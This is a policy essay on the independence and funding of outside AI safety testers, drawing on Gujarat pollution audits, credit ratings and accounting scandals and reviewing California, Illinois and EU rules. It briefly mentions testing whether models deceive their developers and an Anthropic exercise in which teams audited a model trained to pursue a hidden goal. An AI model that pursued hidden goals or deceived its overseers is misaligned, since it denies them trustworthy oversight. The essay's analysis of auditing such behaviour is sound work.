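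Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they and the regulator tried a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. By random selection, 233 plants came under new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

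- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying about $480 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
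- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants still under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors' figures were also suspiciously close together, with some 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

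The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so better firms joining the new scheme can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

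Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured it at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Water pollution accounted for nearly all of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules enlarged the estimate, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

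The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, and many of them stayed over the limit. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that plants cleaned up if an honest report was likely to get them shut down. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

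The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers had no comparison group for the bonus alone. There is also some evidence that the colleges' checks helped, because auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have done much by itself, since an auditor could have taken the money and still invented the readings. They think the changes support one another, because neither repeat checks nor payment from a central pool would do much if plants could still choose the most lenient auditor.

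The reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, by a rough estimate that relies on strong assumptions. It ran for only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the measurements might have started to collude with the auditors. In a typical year, about 30% of plants filed no audit under either system, although they could legally be closed for this. The researchers found signs that these included especially dirty plants.

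Repeating the measurements may be harder for AI. A second team can put the same chemistry questions to the same version of a model, much as a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether the model was deceiving them. Paying testers for agreeing with a second team could teach them to report what they expect that team to say. It would be better to use repeat checks to confirm that testers ran the tests they described and got the scores they reported, and to leave differences of interpretation out of their pay.

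### Credit ratings

Until the early 1970s, investors paid for bond ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers of bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this difference in timing as a natural experiment in a 2012 study. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Once both charged issuers, Standard & Poor's raised its ratings and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds from which the agency could expect larger fees and bonds from financially weaker issuers.

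The conflict became more dangerous when banks started to package mortgages into complicated securities. A few banks brought the agencies a lot of repeat business, and a bank could ask several agencies for a provisional opinion before deciding which to hire. The American government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Part of the reason was that the agencies used poor models and few people expected house prices to fall across the whole country, but some evidence also points to the fees. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which staff who monitored securities after the sale judged them more accurately than staff who dealt with the business side. Another study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more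 when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Reformers mostly left the payment system alone. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the big agencies to agree to charge for their initial reviews, so that they would earn something even if the bank hired a competitor. This reduced the reward for a generous first opinion, but the full fee still went to whichever agency the bank picked. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new securities. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, only required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it.

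The act also made it easier to punish agencies for inaccurate ratings. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the act and reported in 2015 that the agencies had lowered their ratings and issued more false warnings, and that downgrades had become less informative. An agency that can get into trouble only for excessive optimism can protect itself by giving lower ratings. AI testers could react the same way. If the law punishes them for missing a danger but never for raising a false alarm, they may describe every model as dangerous, and developers and regulators will learn to ignore their warnings.

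### Company accounts

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and Andersen soon followed, partly because its staff had destroyed documents about the audit. By the simple calculation above, Andersen should have been honest, because Enron brought in only about half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue and the penalty turned out to be the loss of the whole firm. But incentives have to work on the people who write the report, and the partner in charge of the Enron account had much more of his own career at stake in keeping the client than the firm had of its income.

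Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The company still pays its auditor, but a committee of its independent directors, instead of its executives, is responsible for hiring the firm. The partner in charge must be replaced after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial job at the client, the firm can't audit that client for a year. The new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board also began to inspect audits. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress didn't require it.

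It is hard to tell how much the act improved audits in general, because several rules changed at once and the scandals had frightened companies and auditors. There is better evidence for inspections, which raise an auditor's chance of getting caught. Some governments refused to let the American board inspect auditors in their countries, even those whose clients had shares listed in the United States. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. He found that the auditors open to inspection more often expressed doubts about a company's survival and reported weaknesses in its financial controls, and that their clients appeared to manipulate their earnings less.

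Inspections have not made audits reliably good, however. The board found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023. It picks many of them because they look risky, and a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, but 46% is still a poor result after two decades of inspections. Audit firms can also undermine the inspectors. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included using stolen lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had hired a board employee who brought confidential information with him, and others at the board leaked more after he left. Because KPMG's staff, like Volkswagen's engineers, knew in advance what the test would be, they could tidy up the files before the inspectors came.

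### Who pays the AI testers

Frontier AI testers get most of their money from philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. In September 2026, the companies promised to admit outside assessors but did not specify who would pay for them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the testers need a viable business model.

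METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. In an earlier appeal for donations, its founder, Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule makes sense because many of those employees own shares in the companies METR assesses.

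Foundations and individuals fund METR instead. The Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by the conference company TED, committed about $38 million in October 2024 to a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND, according to RAND (2024). In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It also earns a little from advising the EU AI Office. METR shows that a leading tester can do without developers' fees, at least while donors are this worried about AI. Smaller and newer groups may find it much harder.

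Apollo Research takes the opposite view on fees. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses work where the pay depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation. These rules remove the crudest conflicts of interest but leave the hope of another contract, which is the part of the calculation worth $1 million in the invented example.

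Commercial testers must satisfy their owners as well as their clients. Irregular raised $80 million from investors in 2025, and those investors presumably expect it to grow by selling to the handful of developers whose models it tests. Scale AI sells services to developers and is partly owned by one. Accenture is so large that losing Anthropic's testing work would hardly affect its income, but it has another reason to keep Anthropic happy. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help corporate customers use Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture will therefore assess the safety of a product it makes money by promoting. Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited Enron while also selling it consulting services.

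Good testing is expensive, which gives testers another reason to want a rich client. A realistic test of hacking ability may need software flaws that nobody has published, so the model can't have read about them. One tester said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws alone would cost $1 million to $2 million for a test that used 20 of them.

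### Pressure without a fee

A tester that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access. Without unreleased models and internal records, METR could do little of its most important work, so it has a reason to protect its future access, much as a paid tester has a reason to protect its future contracts. The companies also give METR "significant free tokens", or free use of their models, which it relies on for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Barnes has acknowledged that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave this free use as an example.

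Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, CalMatters reports. In its report on a pilot with several companies that spring, METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships had influenced the design. It had offered the companies a "silent exit option", presumably so that they could drop out without publicity. METR may have had to offer this to get any of them to take part. But if a company can leave quietly when the findings look bad, readers can't tell whether the companies in the final report are typical.

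Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's two new laws on AI auditors, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that evaluators have told her the same worry, that they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Her account is second-hand, and none of these statements shows that a tester changed a particular finding. METR has published conclusions that were inconvenient for Anthropic and has kept working there. But a softened report looks much like any other, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that the pressure has no effect. The researchers in Gujarat could measure the bias only because they sent someone else to take the same readings.

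### What each remedy fixes

Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of funding, including insurers, large business customers and an industry levy. They recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment. Most other remedies leave the company as the tester's customer and try to limit the damage.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves or costs |
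|---|---|---|
| No pay tied to results | Direct rewards for a favourable report | The tester still wants to be hired again |
| Disclosure | Readers can discount a tester with obvious conflicts | The conflicts remain, and readers may not know how much to discount |
| Rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | Each new tester has to learn the company's systems; a lenient reputation still wins clients |
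| Cooling-off periods | Hopes of a job at the company under test | Shrinks a small pool of qualified people |
| Pooled funds | Dependence on one company's payments | Little, if the company still chooses who receives the money |
| Assignment by a public body | The company's power to reward leniency with more work | Possible political influence; less cooperation from the company |
| Random repeat checks | The low chance of getting caught | A second team needs the same access |

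The evidence from Gujarat suggests that rotating auditors works less well than it should in theory. Auditors there already had to leave a plant after three years, but false reports were common, since an auditor who loses one client to rotation can still please the next. Disclosure takes little effort and every tester should practise it, but the gap Bak-Coleman found in the AEF-1 checklist shows that a disclosure form can easily miss a conflict of interest.

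Cooling-off periods would have a bigger drawback, because they would shrink an already small field. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety tests of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. Suppose there are 300, and 60 of them left a developer in the past two years. Barring former employees from all testing for two years would remove a fifth of the field, probably including many of the people who best understand how developers work. It would be more sensible to bar them only from testing the company they left, for a year or two, and to stop testers from negotiating for a job with a company while they are assessing it.

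A pooled fund could be large without costing developers much. If the industry had $100 billion in yearly revenue, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, about ten times CAISSI's budget. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to contribute to such a fund, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But someone other than the developer would also have to choose the tester. If developers still chose, testers would have almost as much reason to please them as before, even if the fund paid.

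### A clearing house for testers

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Siegel Singh and her colleague Nicholas Garcia propose combining the two. Private groups would still do the testing, but a federal body would accredit them against minimum standards, collect fees from developers and assign the testers neutrally. The fees would also help new testing groups get started. Siegel Singh and Garcia prefer this to testing by an independent federal agency because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened such agencies' expertise and their protection from partisan pressure. In California, an expert panel has separately suggested that state officials assign testers.

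This is the closest of the AI proposals to the Gujarat reform, but developers could choose whether to join. A developer that expects a bad report could stay out, as some of the dirtiest plants in Gujarat did even when audits were compulsory. The clearing house would also face the pressure it is supposed to take off the testers. If five developers paid equal fees and one left in anger, the clearing house would lose a fifth of its income, so its managers might hesitate to assign the toughest testers. A compulsory levy would solve this, but Congress would have to pass it.

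The concern about partisan pressure applies to this proposal too. A White House that can push out the head of CAISSI after four days could also pressure whoever assigns the testers. To limit officials' discretion, the clearing house could publish its list of accredited testers for each kind of risk and draw from it at random in public. Officials would then have to break the rules visibly to favour a friendly company.

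Random assignment is also harder when there are few testers. AI testers are more specialised than factory auditors, who can measure smoke at any textile plant. A biology group can't take over a test of whether a model deceives its developers, so for some risks there may be only two or three qualified organisations, and the developer could easily guess which one was coming. Random assignment would still be worthwhile, mainly because the developer couldn't decide who gets the next job. Assignments should probably be long. Duflo and colleagues suggest more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and learning how a frontier developer trains and monitors its models must take at least as long.

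Developers will reasonably object to giving strangers access to their most sensitive systems. They should be able to reject a tester for a specific reason, such as a security problem or close ties to a competitor, if they give the reason in writing and someone else rules on it. Companies may also help an assigned tester less willingly than one they invited. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is legally required, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. Developers could still invite testers they trust to help them improve, but the public should give less weight to those testers' verdicts.

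Relying on donors avoids most of these problems but creates another. Donors who pay for tests because they fear an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming results, and a tester who depends on their money has some reason to sustain that fear. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. Donors can also have ties to developers. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees doesn't cover investors.

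METR has many donors, which limits what any one of them can demand. Other research groups depend more heavily on a single source. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the foundation Coefficient Giving has given Epoch about $35 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch would struggle to replace a donor of that size. Philanthropists can also lose interest, whereas a levy would continue for as long as the law required it.

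More money won't quickly produce more testers under any of these systems. Barnes once said that fundraising partly limited METR's hiring, because salaries at developers had risen so fast. By autumn 2026 METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If every developer had to accept an assigned tester next year, there probably wouldn't be enough good testers. A clearing house could begin with the few tests where a false report would do the most harm, such as those for biological weapons, and spend part of its early income on training people who have never worked for a developer.

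## How should outside testers be licensed and checked?

A clearing house that assigns testers needs a list of people it can trust, and somebody has to decide whom to add and remove. Authorities approve testers in several ways, and the names they use can be misleading. For example, California's new "registration" of AI auditors will work partly like a licence, because certain audits will be illegal without it.

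### Four forms of approval

| Form | What it proves | Who can withdraw it | What the tester then loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The tester has identified itself and accepted some rules | The authority that keeps the register | Its listing, and the right to work if registration is compulsory |
| Accreditation | Experts have examined the tester's competence at particular tests | The accreditation body | A credential that customers and regulators may insist on |
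| Designation | The tester met a government's criteria for a particular role | The government that designated it | That role, though usually not its other business |
| Licence | The tester met the legal conditions for doing the work | The licensing authority | The right to do the work |

Governments often combine these. For instance, an EU country may ask its accreditation body to examine a firm before designating that firm to certify medical devices.

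The threat of losing a licence deters misconduct only if the authority can do without the tester. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four big accounting firms remained. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, American prosecutors let it avoid trial by paying $456 million, reportedly in part because they feared losing another auditor. If only two organisations can test whether a model deceives its developers, a state will hesitate to close either. Licensing testers separately for each kind of test would help, because the state could then suspend a firm's biology testing without stopping its other work.

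### How laboratories earn accreditation

A laboratory seeking accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, applies to an accreditation body such as Britain's UKAS and lists the exact tests it wants covered. Assessors read its procedures, check its staff's training and watch them work. The laboratory has to show that its methods suit their purpose, that its instruments agree with recognised reference measurements, that it knows how uncertain its results are, and that commercial pressure doesn't influence them. After approval, the assessors continue to visit and repeat the full assessment at least every five years.

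Laboratories also compare their results with one another's. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and gives each a score:

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ allowed spread

Suppose the sample is water with 10 micrograms of lead per litre, and the allowed spread is 0.5. A laboratory that reports 10.6 scores 1.2, which is fine, but one that reports 11.8 scores 3.6. Organisers normally treat a score above 3 or below −3 as a failure, and the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

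ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, such as those that check boilers, which examine a product, process or installation and judge whether it meets requirements. Some requirements are general enough to need professional judgement, so the inspectors' training and supervision matter more than the accuracy of an instrument. The 2012 edition also sorts inspection bodies by independence, from outsiders with no link to the product to departments of the company that makes it.

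The two standards fit the two kinds of AI testing that Buck Shlegeris distinguishes. A group that measures how much a model helps novices works like a laboratory, while a group that judges a developer's safety case works more like an inspection body. An AI tester should therefore need separate accreditation for each kind of testing.

### Testing a tester without an answer key

The organiser of the lead test knows the right answer because it put the lead in the water, but nobody knows how much a frontier model would help a novice make a weapon. Some AI testing can be checked without a known answer, because any competent tester who puts a fixed set of questions to a fixed version of a model should get the same score, within chance error. Accreditation could start with this kind of testing, though it is the easiest part of the job.

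Organisers of ordinary proficiency tests often use the participants' average when they have no reference value, but this would be a mistake for tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose five testers each test the same model on 100 hacking challenges. Four report that it solved between 41 and 44, and one reports 62. The highest result probably comes from the tester who is best at eliciting the model's abilities, whereas such an outlier in a chemistry laboratory would probably be an error. If a check of the logs confirms that the model solved the challenges without cheating, 62 should become the reference value, and the other four testers need to explain what they missed.

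Another approach is to test applicants on problems whose answers are already known. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which had neither, did not. An accreditation body could keep a collection of such models, including some with nothing wrong with them to catch testers who raise false alarms. For inspection work, it could give several applicants the same safety case containing a flawed argument and see which of them find the flaw.

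Anthropic's exercise also shows how easily such a test can mislead. The fourth team may have been just as skilled as the others, so an accreditor would have to give every applicant the same access and state on the certificate what that access was. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training. Testers will tell each other what they found, so the accreditor will need new models regularly. It should probably also require testers to renew their accreditation every year, since one that could test the models of 2026 may be unable to test those of 2028.

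### California approves testers

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), private testers that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The law gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, criteria and procedures for withdrawing a designation. Nine days after the signing, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought that deadline forward to 1 May 2027.

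Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the tested company's control. An IVO may accept a reasonable market fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The company could still reward a lenient IVO with its next contract.

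The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must cover false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, failures to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's honesty or competence. Each IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods and disclose relevant changes in its governance and funding. The law doesn't require an IVO to report its findings or name the companies it tested, so an IVO could meet the reporting requirement without disclosing that it had approved every model it tested.

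No developer has to hire an IVO, but doing so may help a company in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But an audit could also help the victim if it warned the company about the danger that caused the harm. A company that expects a bad report therefore has a reason not to commission an audit.

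The bill was more ambitious in July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it.

| | Bill in July 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the system | A seven-member standards commission | The Government Operations Agency, with working groups |
| State standards for AI systems | Two tiers, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety | None |
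| What an IVO should be able to do | Verify that a system has reached an appropriate level of risk and will stay there | Assess risks and identify the metrics and methods it used |
| Where new safety standards come from | The commission, including proposals from independent experts | Existing standards that the agency identifies, and methods that each IVO proposes |
| Must developers hire a tester? | No | No |

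The signed law avoids having a small commission write standards for every use of AI. But California will approve testers without saying what result they should look for. Two IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because they chose different thresholds, and both could keep their designation.

The other law, AB 1405, applies to more auditors but requires less proof of competence. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The executive order requires the agency to open the registry by 1 December 2027, but the ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A university team that only tests what a model knows about chemistry would probably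 not need to register.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications and a written account of its procedures. The law doesn't require the agency to check the auditor's competence first, but the rules on conduct are stricter. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, and for 12 months they can't assign a company's former employee to audit something that person was responsible for there. Nobody may negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment would have broken that rule if it had applied. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from taking a job with a company they had audited for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them start negotiating the day after the audit ends.

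Auditors must also avoid business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. If Accenture wanted to perform a covered audit of Anthropic, the state would have to decide whether their joint business group is such a relationship.

One of the law's best rules requires the audit report to list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's access. However, the auditor only has to give this report to the company. Anyone can complain to the agency about an auditor, and the auditor's own employees have some protection if they do. The agency can then investigate, and can remove the auditor after notice and a reasonable chance to "cure or contest" the problem. An auditor can easily cure a missing form, but it is hard to see how it would cure a false report. Accountants who follow their own profession's rules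 are exempt from several of these requirements, and the state's accountancy board investigates them instead.

The registry will have some audits to oversee. A third law from September, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. California has no such requirement for frontier models.

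### California considers making tests compulsory

California's Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in consultation with the state's emergency office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who had earlier proposed regulatory markets. The report was completed on 16 November. Its summary in the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for the state to set baseline standards and for developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

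An IVO would need a state licence, which the state could revoke if the IVO lost its independence or technical expertise. IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that the report also recommends that California consider having officials assign the testers.

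Giving regulators the unredacted findings would be a big improvement on the September law, under which the state may never learn what an IVO found. Assigning testers to developers should be more than an option to consider, because a licence alone wouldn't stop developers from picking the most lenient tester, as plants in Gujarat could.

Another proposal, for a state surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, seems badly designed because it would make careful testing more expensive. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud-computing service. At a rate of 10%, a developer would pay $500,000 on a thorough $5 million assessment but only $50,000 on a quick $500,000 one. Public computing could be useful to small testers, but a levy on developers' revenue would fund it without adding to the price of testing.

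None of this has legal force unless the legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns. Federal proposals are similar. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from two members of Congress, would have a federal centre license IVOs and make large developers hire one twice a year. The Frontier Act would also create federal licences.

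### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois requires audits but doesn't approve the auditors, the reverse of California's approach. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) confirms that the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

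The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, which would stop Scale AI from auditing Meta. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice.

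Auditors have a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require them to read these materials on its premises and restrict what they copy or write down. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It chooses what to redact, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. A regulator who suspects that a company has removed the worst finding may therefore have to rely on the company's description of what it removed.

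The audit also covers only what the company has promised to do. In WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, said that a company could do everything in its framework, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. If the company had promised only a multiple-choice chemistry test, the auditor would check only that. The audit still has some value, because broken promises are more likely to be noticed. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little for companies this size, so most of the pressure will have to come from publicity.

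### The European rule and its exceptions

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than Illinois by calling for outsiders to test the model itself. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have independent evaluators assess their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

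A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days. In that second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

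The exception for failed searches is a sensible response to a shortage of testers, but a developer could abuse it by advertising poor pay, an impossible timetable or strict limits on publication, and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. The European Commission should ask to see the terms of the call and any applications the developer turned down. An official list of approved evaluators would make the excuse harder to use, because the Commission could ask why the developer hadn't hired someone on it.

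The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that would be €600 million, so the European rule could be much harder to ignore than the one in Illinois.

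### Are there enough auditors?

Industry groups have argued for years that mandatory audits are premature. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. In Illinois, TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

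The shortage may be a good reason to wait for some kinds of audit but not others. If Illinois's law applied to eight developers and each audit took about 24 person-months, as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI did, the audits would keep 16 people busy for a year. Even a field of a few hundred specialists can supply that many, and accountants could do some of the work on internal controls.

California's proposals would need far more people. If the same eight developers each produced three major models a year, and the large tests took 40 to 400 person-months per model, as Stein and colleagues estimate, the state would need 80 to 800 full-time testers. The upper figure is more than the whole field had at the start of 2026. Industry's objection is therefore weak against Illinois's law but fairly strong against an immediate version of California's plan.

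Supporters of mandates reply that the shortage won't end until somebody has to buy audits. They argue that young researchers won't train for a profession with only five possible customers, none of them required to buy. Legislators can announce the requirement well before it takes effect. A 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits only from 2030, to give what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* called the "nascent industry" time to grow, but legislators dropped the requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that Illinois's later start gives the field about a year and a half to prepare.

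Delaying the start of a testing mandate doesn't guarantee that enough good auditors will appear. The EU passed stricter rules for medical devices in 2017 and gave manufacturers years to prepare, but in 2023 it had to postpone deadlines for existing devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices, couldn't handle the work. Gujarat had plenty of environmental auditors, but many were dishonest. Demand creates auditors, but if the tested companies are the customers, it may create auditors who give those companies the results they want. A mandate should therefore include someone to check the auditors from the first year.

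Matt O'Shaughnessy warns that companies do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, and this concern is harder to answer. Anthropic now gives METR an office and broad contact with its staff. Under Illinois's law, it could instead put an auditor in a reading room and restrict note-taking. If lawyers came to treat the required audit as all the outside scrutiny a company needs, the most open developers might become less open.

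But voluntary access depends on the company's goodwill. A developer with something to hide is the least likely to offer access, so a legal minimum matters most for that developer. Legislators can reduce the harm to voluntary work by making clear that the required audit is only a minimum, and by requiring companies to publish what access they gave each tester. The public could then see if a company had restricted the access of a tester such as METR.

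TechNet has also complained about a growing patchwork of state laws, with proposals for IVOs in Ohio, a pilot programme in Connecticut and a study in Virginia. Laboratory accreditation bodies in different countries solved a similar problem by agreeing to accept one another's decisions. States could do the same, so that a tester that passed one rigorous examination wouldn't have to pass a slightly different one in every state.

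### Should testers pay for what they miss?

If an IVO approves a model and someone then uses it to help poison a city's water, the victims may want to sue the IVO as well as the developer. Neither Californian law settles whether they could win. AB 1405 provides for removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general, but not for compensation. The industry groups that opposed it wanted auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence, as accountants do.

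Holding testers liable for every danger they miss would be unreasonable. Suppose a competent test detects four out of five dangerous models. A firm that tests two dangerous models would have a 36% chance of missing at least one, even if its staff did everything right. A small nonprofit could not risk liability for a catastrophe that might cost billions. It would either leave the field or protect itself by raising false alarms, as credit-rating agencies did after the Dodd-Frank Act.

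New York's highest court faced a version of this problem in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the accounts of a rubber importer that turned out to be insolvent, and a lender that had relied on those accounts sued the firm. The court refused to make the accountants liable to the lender for carelessness, because a single mistake could then expose them to claims of any size from any number of strangers. But it held that they could be liable for fraud, which could include certifying accounts without genuinely believing them.

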